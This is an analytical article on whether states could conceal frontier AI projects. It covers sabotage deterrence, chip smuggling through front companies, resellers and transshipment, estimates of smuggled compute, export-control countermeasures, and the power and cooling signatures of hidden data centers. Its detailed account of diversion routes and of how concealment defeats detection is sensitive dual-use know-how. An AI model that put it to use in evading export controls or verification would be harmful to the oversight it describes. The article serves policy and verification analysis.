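# Concealment of Frontier AI Projects under Civilian or Commercial Cover

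## What a state would have to hide, and who would be looking

A frontier AI project is an effort to build AI systems at least as capable as any that exist. It is covert when a state hides its existence or purpose from rivals or inspectors. Governments hid uranium plants and germ-weapon laboratories in the twentieth century, and writers on AI policy now ask whether a government could hide a frontier AI project too. The answer matters because several proposals for keeping the peace between AI powers, from threats of sabotage to arms-control treaties, depend on each side knowing roughly what the other is building.

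### The parts of a project

A frontier AI project needs chips, buildings, electricity, researchers, algorithms and data, some of which are harder to hide than others. Algorithms and data are information, which a state can store almost anywhere. Researchers are harder to hide because they have careers and former colleagues, but a state can limit what any one of them could reveal by giving each worker only the information their task requires, a practice called compartmentalization. The chips, with the buildings and power they need, are closer to heavy industry. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, describes a cluster of thousands of advanced chips as a physical industrial installation that needs power, networking and cooling and depends on a concentrated, brittle supply chain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and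 colleagues) also starts from the hardware, because a physical asset is easier to put checks on than an algorithm or a dataset.

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. Analysts measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, as distinct from using a finished one, and its size is the total number of FLOP it takes. Because chips differ in power, analysts express their combined power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the AI computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

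Suppose a state runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large cluster might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. The run therefore comes to 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a newer chip did the work of two and a half H100s, 4,000 of them would also count as 10,000 H100e and finish the same run in the same time. A count of hidden chips therefore means little without the chip type. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months, and this example falls well within that definition.

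### Why a state might hide one

Fear of attack is the most debated motive for concealment. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reasoned that the first state to control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state. Great powers would therefore sabotage any rival's bid they saw coming, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from trying. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, unlike nuclear deterrence. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems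 do AI research on their own and design their successors.

*Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the attacks threatened under MAIM as a response to the detection of destabilizing projects. A project that nobody detects draws no attack, so MAIM gives a determined state a reason to hide its project. But MAIM can work only if attempts to hide usually fail.

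Jason Ross Arnold challenges that assumption in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that rivals would watch chips, compute and data centers, which may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, was not a secret project, yet its R1 model, which cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow or from many laboratories at once, and that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal from it. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack a harmless program, or it might miss a new model design and do nothing. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread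 false information that made it look further behind than it was.

Others share Arnold's doubts. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists limited visibility among the features that set AI apart from nuclear weapons, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognize the threshold of superintelligence before a rival crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that most projections have a recursion taking months or years. Their first point is a fair defense of MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger, but it concedes that visibility may be poor. Size and heat help an observer find a data center, but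 they help much less in telling whether a known data center is hosting a dangerous training run or a busy chatbot service.

Export controls are a more ordinary motive for concealment. Baker and colleagues count over a dozen countries to which the United States controls exports of high-end AI chips, and a buyer who gets these chips despite the controls has to hide the purchase, even if the use is innocent. Chinese laboratories still want more of them. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), several participants at a 2026 AI conference in China named export controls and trade blacklists, ahead of tariffs, as their main grievance. This motive applies to private companies as well as states, and to chips more than to projects, since a company can keep its suppliers secret while advertising its models.

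A treaty would give states another motive for concealment, though this motive is so far hypothetical. On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's own record of their meeting gives little further detail (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Daley describes what a demanding agreement might require: each side declares in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and undeclared runs above that amount are forbidden. A state that wanted such a run without the monitoring would then have to hide it. Daley expects the bargain to appeal only while neither side thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. If a lead might prove decisive, the leading state would lose by giving warning. Governments that took superintelligence most seriously would therefore be the most tempted to cheat, even though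 they would also have the most reason to want a treaty.

### Existence and purpose

A state can hide that something exists, or leave it in plain view and hide its purpose. It would hide existence mainly through undeclared data centers, which are sites with AI chips that the owner has not reported to those entitled to know about them or trying to find out. It would hide purpose through cover, a false civilian or commercial explanation for a site, purchase, organization or activity. Cover is plausible in AI because the equipment is dual-use, meaning it can serve civilian ends as well as military or prohibited ones. As Daley notes, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. These uses differ in their workload, the job the chips are running, which is not visible from outside the building.

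Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking an agreement in the same way. Verifiers would have to confirm that the owners of known data centers have accounted for all use of those centers, and separately that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Finding a hidden site means searching a whole territory, while checking a known one is closer to an audit and requires access to things that a company or an army would rather keep private.

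The balance between concealment and detection depends heavily on the technology, as older weapons show. Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, often inside a working factory with legitimate trade secrets. Frontier compute falls somewhere between them because it is bulky like a silo, but its purpose is ambiguous like a fermenter's.

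Outside observers can detect that a project exists more easily than they can learn what it is computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state acting alone can learn the broad outlines of another's activities, such as its investments in compute or power, but has no reliable way to learn the details of its computations. Detection could become harder if developers can spread the training of a large model over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, because observers would then have to look for small sites too. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do this, as a deliberately pessimistic premise.

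### The observers

Arms controllers use the phrase national technical means for satellites, signals interception and the other ways a state watches another without its cooperation. Spies, public records and treaty rights add to these. The main observers, with what each has to work with, are:

- Satellites photograph construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors register waste heat.
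- Agencies that intercept signals collect calls, messages and network traffic, and their colleagues who break into computers may come away with documents or code.
- Human intelligence is information from spies, defectors, insiders and interviews, and it can explain what a known building is for.
- Commercial records such as customs forms, company registers and job advertisements can tie a shipment or a site to its real owner, even one who buys through a front company, a firm that operates on behalf of a hidden principal.
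- Journalists piece together records and sources of their own, as in The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), on restricted equipment at a Chinese data center, and CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), on the Chinese ownership behind two American customers.
- Inspectors visit sites, question staff and read logs or sensors, but only where an agreement lets them in.

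Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs, interviews of personnel and national intelligence work as separate layers of verification, each of which could stand on its own if fully built. They treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements. The first three methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower program, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

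Arnold judges that Chinese intelligence has an easier task than American intelligence for now, because security at American laboratories is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic counterintelligence. Chinese companies partly offset this advantage by releasing models openly, which lets foreigners examine them in detail.

### What the public record shows

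No public evidence shows any state running a covert frontier training effort. The closest to a specific allegation is speculation about Beijing Military City, a high-security complex of some 1,500 acres in the southwest of the capital. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that the complex could house a data center for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The site's declared military role would explain the security and excavation, and a nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. But Webster also says that a preliminary, non-specialist check found no public evidence of large AI facilities there. The post explains why the site would suit a hidden data center, but doesn't show that one exists. Webster adds that a government committed to such a program would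 conceal the evidence. That is true, but the lack of evidence is equally consistent with there being no data center at the site.

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing wants such a program. The Wire China has published the argument that China does not appear to be racing toward AGI, while Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal through state planning documents back to 2017. A state seems to have little reason to hide a goal it has published in its plans, but it could still run a hidden program alongside an open one.

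Chip smuggling has led to guilty pleas in court. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips on false paperwork, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A year later, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in a case where prosecutors allege that about $2.5 billion was diverted, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). These pleas establish that people smuggled restricted chips, but not who ended up using them or for what purpose.

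The evidence about who uses smuggled chips centers on DeepSeek. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six unnamed people who said the company was using several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, a claim that has not been tested in court. A senior American official later said much the same in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), adding that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but declining to say how the US government knew.

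In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported physical evidence from published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its investigators recovered traces of the values the models had started from. In six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released since April, the patterns matched Blackwell hardware; earlier models from the same companies matched the older generation that includes the H100. The report says this supports, but does not prove, the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. The press accounts and the official's statement also support that inference, which looks like a good one.

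This is still an inference about hidden chips. The four companies released the models under their own names, and the investigators could do their work only because the weights were public. If a state kept its model private, investigators would have no weights to examine.

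## Obtaining AI chips through front companies, resellers and diversion

A state that could not openly buy AI chips for a covert project would have to smuggle them. The smuggling trade that has developed since 2022 is therefore the best available evidence of how a state might do this, even though most of the smugglers were after money. An advanced Nvidia chip changes hands several times before it is used. Nvidia designs it, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, a company such as Super Micro or Gigabyte builds it into a server, and a distributor or cloud company buys the server. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides which of these sales need a license. After the first sale abroad, the agency knows much less about where the chip goes.

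### Where the trail is lost

Sometimes a front company orders servers in its own name and sends them on, an old method that Iran also used to buy equipment for uranium enrichment. US prosecutors allege that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case left the legal market this way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a statistical study of chip smuggling, draws on the indictment, which identifies the buyer only as Company-1. Prosecutors say that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that brokers forwarded most of them to China. In the indictment, they state outright only that $510 million worth arrived, in April and May 2025. Comparing the orders with the buyer's floor space would have been enough to raise suspicion, and the Bureau did put shipments to Company-1 on hold long before the case became public.

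Other chips move in smaller lots through resellers. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Their 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, also draws on press interviews with Chinese sellers, most of whom said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies overseas. Epoch AI points out that selling these chips is legal in China, so vendors can advertise. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI nonetheless counts all 2,400 chips as diverted.

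Resellers often route chips through a third country, a practice called transshipment. The chips enter that country legally, and a local company then exports them to Hong Kong or mainland China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, used trade data to find 50 such shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one server.

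C4ADS also searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026, these institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts and through companies that lacked credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Of the public cases, these purchases come closest to use by the state, but 56 chips are far too few to train a frontier model. C4ADS warns that its totals almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents.

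The largest quantities of smuggled chips probably move through cloud companies. CNAS describes smugglers who set up a real cloud provider in a third country, buy chips directly from server makers or chipmakers, and re-export some of them. A provider with a working data center and paying customers can explain its orders far better than Company-1 could.

Some Chinese customers use chips that never enter China. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI startup, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in which the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur holds a stake. Aivres then sold them to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, which had already arranged for INF Tech to be the customer. A customs record of that sale would accurately list an Indonesian buyer. The deal appears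 to have been legal at the time, and INF Tech said that it does no military research and complies with US rules.

### Megaspeed and the Shanghai rack

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang founded in 2023, is suspected of having been a large front company. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware, including at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 processors.

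The suspicion about Megaspeed rests largely on the 50,000 missing chips. Some could have been in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed could have resold them to a lawful buyer. The ownership records are also inconclusive. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but could not confirm those ties.

American investigators opened their case in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, according to ChinaTechNews in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. Megaspeed says she left the company that August.

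The case became a public scandal in November 2026 over her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned and returned 11 days later. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. The Justice Department was still pursuing a criminal investigation that month, according to New York Times reporting cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

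New evidence then came from a central-bank registry in China, which records the equipment that companies pledge or lease to raise money. Reuters reporters reviewed dozens of its filings, and their findings appear in The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Companies linked to Alice Huang had raised financing against as many as 764 servers and modules worth $270 million. According to the filings, much of the hardware was at a large data center in Shanghai, the Yangtze River Delta project. Tencent, which had announced a partnership to develop the site in 2020, said it had never owned or operated the project or done business with Megaspeed.

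The registry does not establish that the servers held forbidden chips, or when and how they entered China. One entry lists 128 servers with 1,024 processors and a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 × 10^15 operations a second. That is about 0.97 × 10^15 for each processor, roughly the speed of an H100, which suggests the servers may have held forbidden chips. But the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, runs at the same speed by that measure, so the figures don't show whether anyone broke the law.

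Two days later, Bloomberg reported that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from a Shanghai bank. The collateral was a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that is among the most powerful products Nvidia sells. The loan documents gave the rack's serial number. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), the reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to name the rack's first buyer and said that it complies with all applicable laws.

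A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. Exporting Blackwell chips to China has required a US license since Nvidia first sold them, so these filings are much stronger evidence than the registry entry with the ambiguous speed. The Business Times reports that Jensen Huang once called such hardware too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack stands two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and it is still unclear how this one reached Shanghai.

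The connection with Megaspeed is weaker than the headlines suggest. Shuoyao calls its dealings with the company "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site. It also cites a claim by the Chinese outlet Caixin that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo firm that owns most of Kezhan. The loan documents are good evidence that a Blackwell rack and a Blackwell server were in Shanghai, but they don't explain the 50,000 missing processors.

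### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI's table of documented allegations adds up to 282,000 H100 equivalents. About nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), though neither figure is based on a court finding.

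The model estimates the total in two ways. On the export side, Epoch AI starts with the alleged cases and discounts them, because allegations may be false and diverted chips may have gone somewhere other than China. The model counts the Super Micro case as $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers, and its range for the Megaspeed case includes zero. Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

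The estimate depends most on how the detected cases are scaled up. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), so it multiplies detected chips by four. Multiplying the full 282,000 H100e by four would give about 1.1 million, but the discounts bring the median for the export side down to about 530,000. If the true detection rate were 10 percent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same evidence would imply about 1.3 million.

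The other half of the model starts from the market inside China. Press investigations give a rough idea of how many vendors sell restricted chips and how many chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Its 2025 calculation is similar, but has a higher ceiling for the months when the US government also banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor. This half of the model gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e, with a long upper tail reaching 2.3 million.

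Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the export side because indictments state specific quantities. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. The estimates share some evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that servers the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may be the same ones in the Super Micro indictment. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

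CNAS had earlier estimated smuggling for 2024 alone, at a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled small shell companies and large cloud fronts separately and added them together. Epoch AI's comparison puts the figures side by side, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, for 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
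| Epoch AI, for 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI, for 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, the Epoch AI and CNAS estimates are fairly close on the number of chips, but this is only mild corroboration because Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS work. The estimates differ more in computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent of the chips were from the H100's generation, while CNAS assumes 67 percent. Both assume the rest were older, weaker A100s. In 2025, total computing power tripled while the number of chips rose by about two-thirds, because smugglers had moved on to more powerful Blackwell chips.

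The median estimate of smuggled compute is 66 times the 10,000 H100e needed for the training run calculated earlier. A single project would still have to gather its chips from a market in which hundreds of companies were buying.

### Who bought them, and what gave them away

Most of the buyers in the public cases were commercial: AI developers, cloud companies that rent out servers, and the appliance maker. The universities are the main exception. None of the cases has been traced to a secret state project, and the Shanghai hardware was collateral for bank loans, which would be unusual for equipment in such a project.

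Investigators found much of the evidence in ordinary paperwork, including collateral filings, procurement notices, trade data and a warranty database. The Chinese documents were useful because the people who filled them in had little reason to lie. They needed to hide the chips from American officials, but Chinese lenders wanted an accurate description of the collateral. Raw Story reports that some lenders, including state-linked ones, made loans despite apparently knowing that restricted chips were in the country.

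A state project would leave fewer such traces, because it could pay cash, skip public tenders and keep its equipment out of the credit registry. But it would still need foreign intermediaries, the part of the supply chain that American investigators can reach. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender once also exposes the earlier sales. A government that used the same brokers as other buyers could therefore be exposed by mistakes those brokers made in other deals.

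A government might not need to smuggle chips. Once private companies have brought several hundred thousand H100e into the country, it could take over some of them without a new shipment that anyone abroad might notice. It could also use legal imports. Conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026) allow licensed sales of advanced chips to China, up to half the volume of the same product that goes to American customers. The recipient must screen its remote users, but this condition depends on the good faith of a company that answers to the Chinese government.

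### Following the chips

American countermeasures have focused on the buyer's identity. On May 31, 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a sale of advanced chips needs a license if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer operates. Wise, Leonard and Young, of the law firm Crowell & Moring, date the requirement to 2023 in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In May 2025 the Bureau stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed the requirement, which left exporters unsure whether it still applied. Even Trump administration officials disagreed about whether this had created a gap in which Chinese subsidiaries could lawfully buy chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

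The guidance works against subsidiaries that disclose their parent company. When the customer is a front company, the exporter has to find out who owns it, and the Megaspeed case shows that this can take a long time even when two governments are looking into it.

A broader rule issued in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the Bureau considers unusually prone to diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the sales are reported. The rule also covers foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies, so it would probably apply to a new deal like INF Tech's. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a department rushing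 to look tough after press reports that it had ignored smuggling. Ten days later, Nvidia had halted all shipments to Southeast Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). That should close the busiest known route for now, but it also considerably harms lawful customers there.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted. Trackers can prove where a shipment went and so support a prosecution, but only for shipments that officials already suspected.

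A location check would apply to every chip. A trusted server would send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds can therefore be at most 600 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways, and this rules out China. If a chip fails to answer, its location remains unknown, but the exporter knows which customer to ask about.

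CNAS proposed in 2025 that the Bureau make such checks a condition of export licenses. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had since built location software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check is of little use against a buyer with something to hide, and the Bureau's summary of its November 2026 rule did not list a mandatory check among the measures.

The most complete method would be to count chips where they are made. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the leading AI chips designed outside China, and only a few companies can supply the advanced memory and packaging they need. If those companies reported their output and owners reported what they had installed, the difference would be the number of chips unaccounted for, an upper bound on hidden compute from that source. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed was a small version of this, and it showed the method's weakness: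 it found a gap of 50,000 processors but did not show where any of them were.

A front company can also order chips directly from the manufacturer. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip matching one Sophgo had ordered was found in a Huawei processor. US rules bar Huawei from using TSMC's advanced production. In that case, TSMC's count of the chips was correct, but the customer's name was misleading. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule makes it harder for manufacturers and packagers to treat an unapproved designer's advanced chips as exempt from control.

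Domestic Chinese production is a bigger gap in the count. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei that need not cross a border or appear in TSMC's records. These chips were once a poor substitute. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose hardware was public had been trained on Chinese chips. By Epoch AI's proportions, though, legal imports and domestic production had together given China about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, nearly twice the median estimate for smuggling. Outsiders can estimate SMIC's share from its purchases of foreign chipmaking machines and memory, or by taking apart the chips that Huawei sells. A proper count would require inspectors inside the factories, which China would have to allow.

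## Power, heat and construction footprints of an undeclared AI data center

AI chips in a crate look like any other cargo. Once a state installs them, whether they came from smugglers or its own factories, they draw electricity day and night, and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to be removed from the building.

Because energy is conserved, almost all the electricity a data center uses has to leave the site as heat, apart from a little that leaves as light in fiber-optic cables. An aluminum smelter can use as much electricity as a large data center, but part of that energy leaves as chemical energy in the metal. A data center that draws 10 megawatts (MW) has to shed 10 MW of heat for as long as it runs, or its chips will overheat and shut down. Engineers can choose whether the heat goes into the air, a river or the ground, and they can reduce the extra power that fans and pumps use.

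Evaporative cooling also uses a lot of water. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so a 10 MW site that shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 4 kilograms a second, or 360 cubic meters a day. Air-cooled equipment saves this water but generally needs more electricity.

### Four sizes of data center

An H100 draws about 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network switches and the cooling add to that, but published estimates differ on how much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round figure of 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kW each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, or 1.5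 kW each. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore need between 100 and 150 MW, and 130 MW is a fair middle figure. For smaller sites, the table below uses the round figure of 1 kW per chip.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Floor area | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | One 12-meter container | A shop or small office |
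| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | About 200 m² | The plant room of a hotel, hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About 2,000 m² | A small factory with the cooling of a much larger one |
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Groups of large cooling towers, or long rows of chillers | 20,000 to 100,000 m² | A smelter or a chip factory |

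Koopmanschap and Barten take the figure of 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100e from the AI researcher Joshua Clymer. The area for 1,000 H100e and the lower figure for 100,000 are scaled in proportion from his number. Real sites can take up much more space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data center at Ajman with a footprint of 100,000 square meters.

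The 10,000 H100e site stands out because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building its size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, so a row of them beside a 2,000 square meter building is odd. A 1,000 H100e site is much less conspicuous, because many hotels and mid-size offices have the same chillers. A 100 H100e site uses the packaged air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

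The opening example, a training run on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, would therefore need a site just large enough to look unusual from above.

### How newer chips shrink the footprint

These figures are for the H100, and newer chips do more work per watt. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows this effect at a single site. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, each new building there adds 79 MW of IT power, which is the power used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

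| Date | Buildings running | H100e | IT power | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 1 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 2.0 |
| November 2024 | 2 | 88,000 | 158 MW | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 |
| July 2028 (projected) | 5 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.4 |

The third building adds 111,000 H100e using the same power as the first, which added 40,000. The projected fifth building would add about 400,000, ten times as much as the first. But nobody outside Google has counted the chips. Epoch AI estimates the power from cooling towers and permits, then infers the chips from what Google owned at the time, so the improvement partly reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about Google's purchases. The general trend is still well supported, as Scher and Thiergart cite chip performance per watt growing about 1.6 times a year.

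Satellites and electricity meters detect signs of a data center's power use rather than its computing power. Suppose 10 MW is the smallest site that observers can reliably find. A site of that size could run about 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) when the H100 was the leading chip. After three years in which energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, it could run about 41,000. Any detection limit stated in H100e therefore goes out of date within a few years unless detection improves as fast as the chips. A state limited to older or less efficient chips would need more power and a larger building for the same compute.

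### What open researchers can find

Epoch AI also runs a public survey of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, a search usually starts with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

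Data halls can look much like warehouses from above, so researchers at Epoch AI look for equipment around them. A modern AI data center usually has cooling units with visible fans, a row of backup generators along its walls and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most informative because the researchers can use them to estimate power. They count the units and fans, measure the fans' diameter, and calculate how much heat the units can remove, using a model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then divide the total by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a member of the group, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they can then relate power to compute and cost.

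In one test, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, almost exactly matching the capacity in a permit. That is about 30 MW per tower, so five towers could cool 100,000 H100s, not counting spares. Epoch AI says estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The researchers must first identify the equipment correctly. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

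Permits provide some details that images don't show. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators, the owner and even the floor plan. Companies that want privacy file under other names. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers using obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as they can. A military project might not file public permits.

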